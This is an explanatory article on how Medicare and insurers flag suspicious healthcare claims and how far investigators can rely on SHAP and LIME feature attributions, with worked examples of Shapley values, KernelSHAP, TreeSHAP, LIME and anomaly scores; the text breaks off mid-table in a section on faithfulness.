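# Reliability of SHAP and LIME explanations for investigators reviewing flagged healthcare claims

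## How healthcare claims are flagged and reviewed

Health insurers and public health programmes receive far more claims than their staff can read. A claim is a provider's request for payment for a service to a patient. Providers include doctors, hospitals, laboratories and wheelchair suppliers. Insurers use statistical models to flag suspicious claims or providers for a person, called an investigator, to review. The flag is usually based on a risk score, a number the model assigns to the claim or provider.

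Many tools show the investigator a feature attribution alongside the score. This is a list that gives each input to the model a positive or negative share of the credit for the result. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are the two best-known methods for computing one. Both are post-hoc, meaning that they are separate from the model and are applied after it is finished. How far an investigator can rely on them depends on both the mathematics and the decision the investigator has to make.

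Traditional Medicare offers a well-documented example of that decision. In this part of the US federal health programme for elderly and disabled people, the government pays providers directly for each service. *Medicare* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the agency responsible for Medicare, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), uses data analysis against fraud. Medicare as a whole pays more than 1.4 million providers for more than a billion claims a year. Traditional Medicare alone spent nearly $481 billion on about 34 million people in 2025, according to a separate GAO report, also titled *Medicare* (November 2026).

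### From a claim to a flag

The main tool is the Fraud Prevention System (FPS). A 2010 law required the agency to use predictive modelling, and the system began operating in 2011, according to CMS's leaflet *Fraud Prevention System 2*. It monitors about 4.5 million claims a day, groups its alerts by provider and ranks them by risk, according to CMS's privacy assessment *Fraud Prevention System 2.0* (2024). In May 2026 Jeneen Iwugo, acting director of CMS's Center for Program Integrity, said that FPS runs about 250 models a day. She has roughly 500 staff and no time to review every claim, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has ‘longer leash’ to fight fraud now* (2026).

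FPS uses automatic rules, called edits, to deny claims that break Medicare's coverage requirements. Medicare's edits catch problems such as two services that a provider should not bill together, without estimating the likelihood of fraud. FPS also has models that estimate how likely fraud is for a given provider. GAO found that these models generally do not assess whether a single claim is potentially fraudulent, and CMS officials say the agency has no authority to deny a claim on analytics alone.

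An explanation of a Medicare risk score mostly describes a billing pattern. The score's inputs are summaries over weeks or months, such as how fast a supplier's claims have grown or how far away its patients live. The investigator still has to find out which claims, if any, were false.

Peraton's *Fraud Prevention System* (2024), a product sheet from the contractor that operates FPS, describes a screen that shows investigators the flagged providers with several numbers for each. The risk score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the relative probability that the provider is fraudulent. A priority score, on the same scale, gives the recommended order of work. Two other numbers are forecasts about the investigation more than about the provider. The actionability score is the probability that an investigation will end in an administrative action, and the timeliness figure is the predicted number of days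 that will take.

### From a flag to a decision

Flags from the Fraud Prevention System (FPS) go to the Unified Program Integrity Contractors, or UPICs, which CMS pays to find and investigate suspected fraud in five regions. UPICs also get leads from law enforcement, from complaints by patients and providers, and from their own models, some of which run daily. CMS officials told GAO that about 40 percent of UPIC cases in fiscal years 2022 through 2024 involved FPS during the investigation.

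UPIC staff first review and rank the leads, using the FPS risk scores as one guide, and open a formal case where a lead points to fraud. They may then interview patients and the provider, visit the premises, and go through claims by hand. The kind of pattern the models find also suggests what evidence to collect. For example, a sudden rise in deliveries is a reason to call patients and ask whether anything arrived.

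If the evidence points to fraud, the contractor refers the case to the health department's inspector general, and prosecution may follow. It can also recommend that CMS act on its own authority. GAO's figures for the same three years cover both routes:

| Action | Effect | Providers or referrals (FPS-linked) | CMS estimate of payments prevented, $ million (FPS-linked) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepayment claim review | Holds payment while staff check medical records | 1,163 (no data) | 27 (no data) |
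| Automated prepayment denial | Denies specified claims from one provider, or claims whose records do not arrive in time | 26,819 (no data) | 132 (no data) |
| Overpayment recovery | Collects money already paid in excess | 6,825 (2,482) | 652 (304) |
| Payment suspension | Stops payments temporarily during an investigation | 1,160 (423) | 2,579 (1,073) |
| Revocation or deactivation | Ends a provider's enrolment, or pauses its right to bill | 569 (164) | 7,962 (505) |
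| Referral to law enforcement | Passes the case on for possible prosecution | 709 (328) | 554 (176) |

CMS links a case to FPS whenever the system's information helped develop the lead, even if it contributed nothing material afterwards, so FPS flags probably caused fewer than the 423 suspensions linked to the system. The dollar totals also depend heavily on one scheme. About $7 billion comes from 2024 revocations with no link to FPS, and most of that amount involves 15 suppliers of urinary catheters.

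According to the Department of Justice, the people behind the catheter scheme bought equipment companies that already had the right to bill Medicare. In a short time, the companies billed more than $4 billion for catheters that CMS alleges patients neither needed nor received. CMS suspended the payments and says it stopped over 99 percent of the money. Investigators call this kind of fraud a "bust-out" scheme, and it is much of the reason fraud review is hurried. Since 2023, FPS and some UPICs have run analyses earlier in claims processing to catch spikes before Medicare pays. They have 14 days to do so for electronic claims, according to remarks by Iwugo that the consultancy Guidehouse reported.

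In 2025 CMS also set up the Fraud Defense Operations Center, a "war room" where lawyers, investigators and other officials decide the highest-risk cases on the spot. Iwugo says they meet for three hours twice a week.

CMS counted 7,701 Medicare providers and suppliers under investigation and 537 payment suspensions in 2025, and was withholding $5.7 billion at the end of that year. The agency wants to suspend providers much faster, according to Robles (2026) in *CMS hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over next six months, official says*. Unless it also adds investigators, each will have less time per flag and will find a ready-made list of reasons more attractive.

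Private insurers told GAO that they use the same types of model in much the same way, to find leads and to support suspensions or prepayment reviews, not to deny claims immediately. GAO spoke to only five insurers, two industry organisations and three software vendors, and it warns that they do not represent the whole industry.

### Features, labels and thresholds

GAO lists eight types of model that CMS and its contractors use. The models differ in where their definition of "suspicious" comes from, which is the difference that matters for explaining a score.

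In the simplest case, a person writes the rule for flagging claims. For example, a rules-based model might flag any provider who bills for more than 24 hours of care in a single day. Such a flag needs no explanation beyond the rule itself.

A supervised model is trained on past cases, each consisting of features and a label. A feature is one input to the model, such as a provider's monthly billing volume, and the label is the recorded answer, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate". Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as well as possible. The model can then score providers whose labels are unknown. GAO calls this approach predictive analytics.

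The usual supervised model for tabular data like billing summaries is a tree ensemble. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether billing more than doubled this quarter and, if so, whether the supplier changed hands in the past year. One small tree is easy to read but often inaccurate, so an ensemble combines hundreds. In a random forest, each tree trains on a random part of the data and the model averages their answers. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The combined scores are more accurate, but nobody can follow hundreds of trees to see how they produced a given score. SHAP and LIME were developed to help explain such scores.

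Anomaly detection needs no labels. It measures how far a provider departs from its own past or from peers in the same specialty or area. It can detect a scheme no one has seen before, which a supervised model may well miss. But unusual billing often has an innocent cause. UPIC representatives told GAO that clinicians and medical coders help develop the models for this reason, since a doctor knows that a seasonal illness will increase certain treatments and that the extra bills are legitimate.

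However the score is produced, someone has to choose a threshold above which the system raises a flag. This is hard because fraudulent providers are presumably a small minority. Suppose, with invented rates, that 1 percent of Medicare's 1.4 million providers commit fraud, and that a model flags 80 percent of those along with 2 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 11,200 fraudulent providers and about 27,700 honest ones, so about seven in ten flags will be false positives, even with a 2 percent error rate for honest providers. A higher threshold would spare many honest providers but let more fraud through. An agency that investigates some 7,700 providers a year could not work through all 39,000 flags, so much depends on how it triages them.

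### Fraud, abuse, waste and error

Fraud means obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, and GAO notes that a court or another adjudicating body determines whether an act was fraud. Until then, investigators are dealing with potential fraud. Some cases leave little doubt. CMS (2026) describes one owner who enrolled 14 laboratories and billed more than $24 million for services, although none of the laboratories was operational.

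Most questionable billing is not clearly fraud. Abuse is billing that departs from accepted practice and costs the programme money, without proof of intent to deceive, as when a clinic routinely orders tests of little use. Waste is overuse or inefficiency, such as repeating a scan because the first is in another hospital's files. An error may be just a wrong code. Fraud differs from all three because it requires intent, which claims data do not record. A high share of visits billed at the top rate could come from a dishonest doctor, a careless clerk, or a specialist whose patients are very ill.

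Official statistics track improper payments, a wider category than fraud that covers any payment that fails to meet the programme's requirements. Traditional Medicare made an estimated $28.83 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*, which also quotes CMS's warning that the figure does not measure fraud. The total includes underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to show whether they were proper. Iwugo has spoken of $100 billion in fraud that her office still needs to capture, but GAO says no reliable estimate of Medicare fraud exists.

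Few providers ever receive a court's verdict, so whoever trains a supervised model needs a stand-in for the label "fraudulent", and the obvious one is a past decision by CMS. The agency already judges its FPS models partly by the administrative actions that follow from their leads, and Peraton's actionability score predicts such actions. A model trained on these labels estimates how closely a provider resembles those CMS has acted against before, so an explanation of its score accounts for that resemblance rather than for the likelihood of fraud.

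### What an attribution panel shows

A typical attribution panel has the risk score at the top and, below it, the features that moved the score, ranked by size and marked with a plus or minus sign. Take an invented equipment supplier with a score of 0.74, in a region where the average supplier scores 0.10:

| Feature | Value for this supplier | Share of the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in catheter claims since last quarter | 900% | +0.34 |
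| Patients who live over 100 miles away | 62% | +0.21 |
| Months since a change of owner | 2 | +0.12 |
| Patients with an earlier visit to the ordering doctor | 71% | −0.04 |
| Years in Medicare | 11 | −0.02 |
| All other features together | | +0.03 |

Positive entries raised the score from the average, and negative entries lowered it. Together they account for the full difference between the average of 0.10 and this supplier's score of 0.74. The average is the baseline against which the method compares this supplier, and a different baseline would give different numbers. The entries describe only how the model calculated the score. The top one shows that rapid growth raised it, but not whether anyone received the catheters.

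People hope such a panel will speed up reviews. An investigator who sees that growth and distance drove a score of 0.74 knows which records to pull, instead of starting with the number alone. The panel might also improve decisions, because an investigator who sees that a clinic's score rests on a surge of influenza tests in January can close the lead. The list of reasons can go into the case file, where a supervisor or an appeals body can later check why an investigator opened the case.

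CMS said in 2025 that explainable AI supports human oversight of critical decisions and "enables fair and accountable enforcement actions" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS launches ‘chili cook-off’ AI competition to tackle Medicare fraud*). The agency also said that detecting a pattern is not enough to determine fraud.

### The 2025 competition for explainable detection

The occasion for those remarks was the Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition, a public contest that CMS opened on August 19, 2025. The agency wanted to learn how ready the industry was to apply explainable machine learning to Medicare claims, and to find methods that would reduce manual work while keeping people in charge. CMS's summary of the results, *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026), describes the contest's design.

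In the first phase, anyone could submit a research proposal within a month. An independent panel scored the proposals on five criteria, each worth 20 percent: relevance and impact, innovation and technical merit, explainability and interpretability, feasibility, and clarity. The panel judged explainability from the written proposals.

CMS received 259 submissions from 34 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 53 percent proposed rules-based methods of explanation, 50 percent proposed SHAP or LIME, and 49 percent proposed methods that use graphs or networks, for example to show which providers share patients. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many teams combined methods. SHAP or LIME appeared in about 130 submissions, enough to show that they are a standard answer when a client asks for explainability.

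Ten finalists then had about a month to analyse real claims from 2022 through 2024 for a random 5 percent of Medicare patients. The data consisted of hospice, equipment and Part B claims (Part B covers doctors' services, among other things). Providers are hard to score from a sample of patients, because a small practice may have only a few claims in it. The finalists still reported seven kinds of suspicious behaviour, most often billing for unnecessary services. Many built interactive dashboards to make their results understandable. Some drew networks of suspicious actors or used large language models to describe the output in words. SHAP values were used to show which features most influenced the predictions, but CMS does not say how many finalists used them. The actuarial firm Milliman won in December 2025 with a risk score that investigators can break down into its components.

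Little public information is available about the use of SHAP or LIME in live claims systems. GAO's March 2026 report describes FPS at length but mentions neither method. Peraton's sheet lists the scores on the investigator's screen, but neither it nor the FPS privacy assessment names a technique for explaining them. FPS could still use SHAP or LIME without public notice, because only CMS, its contractors and law enforcement can see the system. GAO's account of private insurers covers the types of model they run but not how their software explains a score.

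It is unclear how CMS will use the competition's results. GovCIO Media & Research's *CMS Uses Explainable AI to Strengthen Medicare Fraud Detection* reported that the agency will use Milliman's model to help investigators and reduce false positives. In its own summary, CMS said only that several submissions showed potential for use in its existing work. In March 2026, Kim Brandt, the agency's chief operating officer, told a House subcommittee that the competition's insights and tools "will guide us" in adopting new technology. Her testimony, published by CMS's parent department, HHS, gave no date for any new tool and did not mention SHAP or LIME.

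## How SHAP and LIME divide a score among features

For a model with d features, a feature attribution is a list of d signed numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, that applies only to the case under review. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) treats the outputs of both SHAP and LIME as such lists.

An attribution is additive if its numbers account for the whole gap between the case's score and the baseline score:

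f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here f(x) is the score of case x, and φ₀ is the baseline score. The invented panel for the catheter supplier was additive in this sense. SHAP values are additive by design, but LIME's coefficients usually are not.

Infinitely many sets of feature contributions add up to the same score. SHAP and LIME use different rules to choose one.

### A score with three features

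Suppose a model scores providers from 0 to 100 using three yes-or-no features. A is 1 if the provider's billing volume is unusually high. B is 1 if it uses the top-paying codes unusually often. C is 1 if many of its patients live far away. The score is

10 + 20A + 10B + 40AB

The model receives C but makes no use of it, so there are only four possible scores:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
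| A = 0 | 10 | 20 |
| A = 1 | 30 | 80 |

The flagged provider has all three features and scores 80. The baseline is a provider that has none of them and scores 10, which leaves 70 points to divide among the features.

High volume adds 20 points regardless of the other features, and frequent top codes add 10, so these points are easy to assign. The remaining 40 points come from an interaction. They appear only when A and B occur together, so they can't be credited to either feature alone. Tree ensembles contain many interactions because each question in a tree depends on the answers to earlier ones.

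### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for this kind of problem in 1953, for players who win a sum together and have to share it. In the version for models, the features are the players. Start from the baseline, switch the features one at a time to the values they have in the flagged case, and note how much the score changes at each step. The result depends on the order, so do this for every order and take the average:

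| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 0 |

The 40 points from the interaction between A and B go to whichever comes later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 20 of those points in addition to its own effect.

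The usual formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i. Let S be a set of features that are already present, |S| the number of features in it, and v(S) the score when only those features have the values of the flagged case. Then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in score when feature i joins the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A in the example, S can be empty, B alone, C alone, or B and C, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The changes are 20, 60, 20 and 60, and the weighted sum is again 40.

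Averaging over orders could look like an arbitrary choice. The argument for it is that Shapley proved it to be the only rule that meets four requirements, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out in modern notation:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full difference from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features get equal shares.
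- Dummy: a feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

The example shows why these rules allow only one answer. By additivity, the terms 20A, 10B and 40AB can be divided separately. In 20A, B and C have no effect, so the dummy rule gives them nothing and efficiency gives A all 20 points. In the same way, B gets all of 10B. In 40AB, A and B are interchangeable, so each gets 20. The totals are 40 for A, 30 for B and 0 for C. The general proof breaks any score into terms of the same kind.

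The Shapley value splits the 40 points equally between high volume and frequent top codes because of its symmetry requirement, which is a convention about fair division. Nothing about billing shows that the two features deserve equal credit. An investigator might well regard the coding as the suspicious part and the volume as what makes it expensive, but the Shapley calculation doesn't take that judgment into account.

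Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain individual predictions when Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a score with the same kind of additive formula. They also proved that only Shapley values give such a formula three properties at once. The first, local accuracy, is another name for efficiency. The second, missingness, means that a feature absent from the case gets no credit. The third, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's share does not fall.

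The proof holds once someone has chosen how to define v(S). Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software must substitute a value. The example substituted zero for every missing feature, and a different baseline would give different shares.

### KernelSHAP

With three features there are eight sets to score. With 50 there are about 10¹⁵, so practical tools need a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP works on any model, because it needs only the ability to submit inputs and read the scores. It has four steps:

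1. Choose sets of features to treat as present.
2. For each set, build an input that keeps the flagged case's values for the present features and takes the rest from background data, which are records of comparison providers. Run the model. If there are several background records, average the scores.
3. Give each set a weight that depends only on its size.
4. Fit a linear formula to the scores by weighted least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible. The formula must match the baseline score and the flagged case's score exactly.

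The weight of a set with |S| of the d features present is

(d − 1) / ( (d choose |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) )

where "d choose |S|" is the number of different sets of that size. Very small and very large sets get the most weight. With ten features, a set of one or nine counts 70 times as much as a set of five. These are the sets that show most directly what a feature does by itself or what the model loses without it. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every set included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

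The example confirms this. With three features, every set of one or two features has the same weight. Call the coefficients a, b and c, which must add up to 70. With only A present, the score is 20 above the baseline and the formula gives a, so the squared error is (a − 20)². With only B and C present, the score is 10 above the baseline and the formula gives b + c, which equals 70 − a, so the squared error is (a − 60)². The sum of these two errors is smallest halfway between 20 and 60, at a = 40. The same reasoning gives b = 30 and c = 0.

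The coefficients are exact Shapley values, but the linear formula still approximates the model poorly because no linear formula can reproduce an interaction. For a provider with high volume alone, the formula gives a score 40 points above the baseline, while the model gives one 20 points above. SHAP divides one score exactly, but that division can be a poor guide to other scores, including those of slightly different providers.

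Real tools score only a sample of the possible sets of features. The SHAP software library's documentation gives a default of 2,048 samples plus two for each feature, or 2,148 sets for a model with 50 features. The shares are therefore estimates and can vary between runs. Since version 0.47, the library also keeps only ten features by default, so a zero from KernelSHAP can mean either that the model ignores the feature, like C, or that the feature was not in the top ten.

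### TreeSHAP

Tree ensembles are the models most likely to score billing summaries. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) present TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley values for these models without sampling. It works from the trees themselves instead of only submitting inputs to the model.

The invented model can be written as one tree that checks A and then B, with scores of 10, 20, 30 and 80 at its four end points, or leaves. To find the score with only A present, the calculation first follows the "yes" branch for A, because that is the flagged provider's answer. B is absent, so the calculation then follows both branches and averages their scores, weighted by the number of training cases that went each way. If half of the high-volume providers in the training data also used top codes often, the average is half of 30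 plus half of 80, or 55.

Repeating that walk for every set of features would take far too long. TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and records the proportion of all the sets that would reach each branch. It keeps separate records for sets of different sizes because the Shapley formula weights them differently. At each leaf, it uses these records to calculate how much the leaf's score contributes to the share of each feature on the path. Since shares are additive, the algorithm can process each tree separately and add the results.

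For T trees with up to L leaves each, a depth of D and M features, the direct method takes on the order of T × L × 2^M steps, while TreeSHAP takes on the order of T × L × D². For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, that is roughly 10⁸ steps instead of 10³⁶. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds, fast enough to attach an attribution to every flag. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) later extended the work from explaining single predictions to describing a whole model.

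The 2018 paper also shows what goes wrong with the Saabas method, an older method for trees that lacks consistency and is named after its author. It follows a case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average score at the split on that feature, so in effect it uses only one order of the features. For example, a tree might score a patient's disease risk as 80 if both fever and cough are present and 0 otherwise, with an average of 20, and split on fever first. For a patient with both symptoms, the average rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40.

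If the model changes so that cough also adds 10 points of its own, cough becomes more important, so the tree splits on it first and the averages go from 25 to 50 to 90. Cough's credit drops from 40 to 25 even though its effect has grown, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

Lundberg and colleagues showed the first of these trees to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what SHAP gives. This is mild evidence that people find the symmetry rule natural, at least when the two symptoms play identical roles.

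Two software settings determine what a TreeSHAP panel means. The first is how the software handles absent features. According to the documentation for the SHAP library's tree explainer, if the analyst supplies background data, the software by default fills in absent features from those records. Otherwise, it uses the counts of training cases in the trees, as in the walk above. In the example, an all-zero background record gives attributions of 40 and 30. Training counts spread evenly over the four leaves give 25 and 20, measured from an average score of 35.

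The other setting is the unit. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program, the default output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "fraudulent" to the probability of "legitimate". A score of 0.74 is about 1.05 in log-odds and a baseline of 0.10 is about −2.20, so the shares for the catheter supplier would add up to about 3.24 rather than 0.64. An investigator could not read a share of 1.5 as a change in probability, because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The library can explain probabilities instead, but only with background data.

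### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. The method builds a small linear model that imitates the original one near a single case. The aim is an explanation short enough for a person to read and accurate near that case, even if no short explanation could cover the whole model.

First, the analyst describes the case in terms a person can understand, usually as a list of yes-or-no components. These need not be the features that the model uses. For a text they could be the presence of each word, and for a provider they could be statements such as "volume is unusually high". The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

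1. Perturb the case: make many altered copies, each with a random selection of components switched off.
2. Query the model for the score of each copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a sparse linear model to the weighted scores. The software first selects a fixed number of components, K, with Lasso, a type of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those K by weighted least squares.

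LIME's explanation consists of the coefficients of the linear model it fits. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

The weight in step 3 is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. A small σ makes distant copies almost irrelevant. In the example, let D² be the number of features switched off, and leave C aside because it never affects the score. The four possible copies are then the original provider, the provider without A, the provider without B, and the provider without either. The coefficients depend on how much weight each copy gets:

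| Weighting | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of B | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four copies equal | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| LIME's formula with σ = 1 | 49 | 39 | 88 |
| Almost no weight on the copy without A and B | 60 | 50 | 110 |

Equal weights reproduce the Shapley values here because only two features are active, but the fit is poor. The fitted scores are 0, 30, 40 and 70, while the model's are 10, 20, 30 and 80, so every fitted score is off by 10 points, including the flagged provider's.

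As the weight on the most distant copy falls towards zero, the linear model fits the other three copies more closely, and its coefficients approach 60 and 50. These are the amounts the score would drop if A alone or B alone were switched off. Each includes the whole 40-point interaction, so they add up to 110, although this provider scores only 70 points above the baseline. The coefficients therefore describe the model well near this provider but do not divide the provider's score between A and B.

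KernelSHAP fits the same regression as LIME, but with different weights, no limit on the number of features, and a requirement to match the two end scores. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for setting its weights by rule of thumb, because doing so sacrifices local accuracy, consistency or both. That matters if the panel is supposed to divide the score among features. But if an investigator wants to know how the score would respond to a small change in the case, LIME with a narrow width is more accurate in this example.

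Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. An investigator who saw "typical error: 10 points" beside the coefficients would know that something was missing. The choice of K also matters, because with K = 1 the panel would show only A, although half of the interaction that produced the flag comes from B.

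### What a reader can conclude

The SHAP values in the example show only that this provider scores 70 points more than a provider with none of the three features, and that, averaged over all orders of adding the features, A accounts for 40 of those points and B for 30. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinical researchers, interprets SHAP values the same way for a patient: if the average risk is 10 percent and this patient's is 15, the shares account for the extra five percentage points.

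Sarpong and Commey list claims from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions. Two examples are that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's share, and that the feature caused the prediction.

Suppose the threshold for a flag in the example is 40, and the investigator discovers that B is wrong because the software compared the provider with the wrong specialty. The model gives a provider with A but not B a score of 30, so there should be no flag. An investigator who instead subtracted B's share of 30 from the score of 80 would get 50 and wrongly let the flag stand. Removing A would lower the score by 60, although A's share is only 40. The safe way to find out what a correction does is to correct the record and run the model again.

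Lundberg, Erion and Lee partly solve this by reporting interactions separately. Their SHAP interaction values would give A a main effect of 20 and B a main effect of 10, and split the 40-point interaction equally between them. The investigator can then see that the score depends heavily on the combination, and that removing A would remove its own 20 points and all 40 from the interaction. The table is harder to read, though, because 50 features form 1,225 pairs.

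The attribution also doesn't support the claim that there was any fraud, or that high volume caused it. C's share of zero means only that this model doesn't use distance. Distant patients may still be a warning sign, so an investigator who has another reason to call them should still do so.

Attributions can also reveal a fault in the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94 percent accurate on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. A fraud model could have the same fault. If a provider's enrolment number ranked first in the panel, it would be sensible to check the training data before suspecting the provider.

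### SHAP for anomaly scores

SHAP's mathematics is the same wherever the score came from, so it also applies to anomaly detection. There, the score measures how unusual a provider is, and each feature's share is the part of that unusualness credited to that feature.

A common method is the isolation forest. Each of its trees splits the data at random, choosing a random feature and a random cut-off each time, until the cases are separated. An odd case ends up alone after few splits, while an ordinary one takes many. The anomaly score of a case x among n records is

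s(x, n) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n))

where E(h(x)) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the number to expect for a data set of that size. A case that takes the expected number scores 0.5. One that takes half as many scores about 0.71, and the score approaches 1 for the most extreme cases. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026) combines this method with SHAP so that auditors can see the main driver of each flag.

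The meaning of a share's sign depends on the quantity being divided. *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) puts a minus sign in front of the formula, so the most unusual cases score lowest. A negative share then marks a feature that made the provider look unusual. It means the same if the software divides the number of splits among features instead of the score, since fewer splits mean a more unusual case.

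*Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a study of access to patient records, describes an isolation forest that flagged a nurse who had opened a patient's record at 2:15 a.m., 18 days after discharge and at a different provider from the patient's usual one. SHAP gave large positive shares to the provider mismatch, the hour and the days since discharge. All three are worth asking the nurse about, since the nurse may have had a good reason to open the record.

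The features in billing data can be harder to interpret. In *Exploring a Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which covers billing by mental healthcare providers, the most influential feature is labeled "PayT_6_t18", which refers to a payment term at an earlier point in the sequence of records. An investigator would need that label translated into plain language to use the panel.

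Other anomaly detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal records and rebuild them. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, the gap between the record and the rebuilt version. This error is a sum over features, but a feature's share of it doesn't always show whether that feature is abnormal. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) point out in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* that a normal feature can have a large error when a feature that usually moves with it is abnormal. The network has learned how the two usually vary together, so it rebuilds both badly when they don't match.

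Takeishi and Kawahara instead use Shapley values with a definition of an absent feature designed for anomaly scores. To score a set of features, they hold those features fixed and adjust the others, within the neighbourhood of the case, until the anomaly score is as low as possible. The remaining score reflects how anomalous the fixed features are.

The definition can change how the score is divided. Suppose a clinic's monthly visits and laboratory orders normally match, and the anomaly score is the difference between them. A clinic reporting 300 visits and 100 orders scores 200. Compared with a typical clinic that has 100 of each, visits get all 200 points. Under Takeishi and Kawahara's definition, visits and orders get 100 points each, because neither number is unusual alone if the other can be adjusted far enough to match it. The even split arguably reflects the evidence better, since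 the score cannot show whether the clinic inflated its visits or failed to record its orders, but it gives the investigator less guidance.

The choice of background data raises a similar problem. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background records that resemble the anomaly, so that the comparison accounts for its context. For a clinic's January claims, this would favour records from other winter months over the yearly average.

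Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, study whether Shapley values can identify which input is abnormal, using sensors rather than claims. They assume an ideal classifier for every set of sensors. They prove that if the readings are independent, a test based on a sensor's Shapley value makes exactly the same decisions as one that scores the sensor alone, so the extra computation has no benefit. When two sensors are strongly correlated and the first has a constant error added, the Shapley test does better if the correlation is positive and worse if it is negative.

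*On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025), an earlier paper with a less ideal classifier, reports a more worrying failure. When only the second of two correlated sensors is faulty, the Shapley test can also flag the first, and the probability of this mistake approaches one as the fault grows. Billing features are often correlated too, since a clinic with more patients usually has more visits, tests and claims. When one of these features ranks first on an anomaly panel, the investigator has reason to check the features that normally move with it before deciding which is abnormal.

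## Whether an attribution describes the model correctly

A feature attribution is faithful to the degree that it correctly describes how the model produced its score. If a model flags a provider for bad reasons, a faithful attribution lists those reasons.

The model in the three-feature example is 10 + 20A + 10B + 40AB, where A is high volume, B is frequent use of top codes and C is distant patients. C isn't in the formula, so an attribution that lists C as something the model used is wrong. Real fraud models have no formula this short to check against, so people rely on other signs of quality, all of which can look good even when the attribution is unfaithful.

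### Plausibility, adding up and fit

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to an expert. An investigator would probably accept a panel that listed patient distance first, because distance is a familiar warning sign in equipment fraud, even though this model does not use it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its top features matched their business intuitions, but the match showed only that the list was plausible.

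SHAP values also add up to the gap between the score and the baseline, but this does not prove that they are accurate. In the example, the values 40, 30 and 0 add up to 70. The values 0, 0 and 70 have the same sum, even though they attribute the whole gap to the one feature the model never uses. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reasonably describes the property as "a sort of normalization".

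Benchmark scores for "fidelity" can obscure this point. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) tested SHAP and LIME on random forests for four health data sets. It defines score fidelity as 1 minus the gap between the model's probability and the probability rebuilt from the explanation. TreeSHAP scored 1.000 on all four data sets, which the paper describes as an expected property of the method. The list that gives all 70 points to C would also score 1.000.

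For LIME the measure does carry information, because LIME's linear model can miss the score it is meant to imitate. Decision fidelity, in the last column, is the share of cases in which the linear model reaches the same yes-or-no answer as the forest:

| Data set | Records | LIME score fidelity | LIME decision fidelity |
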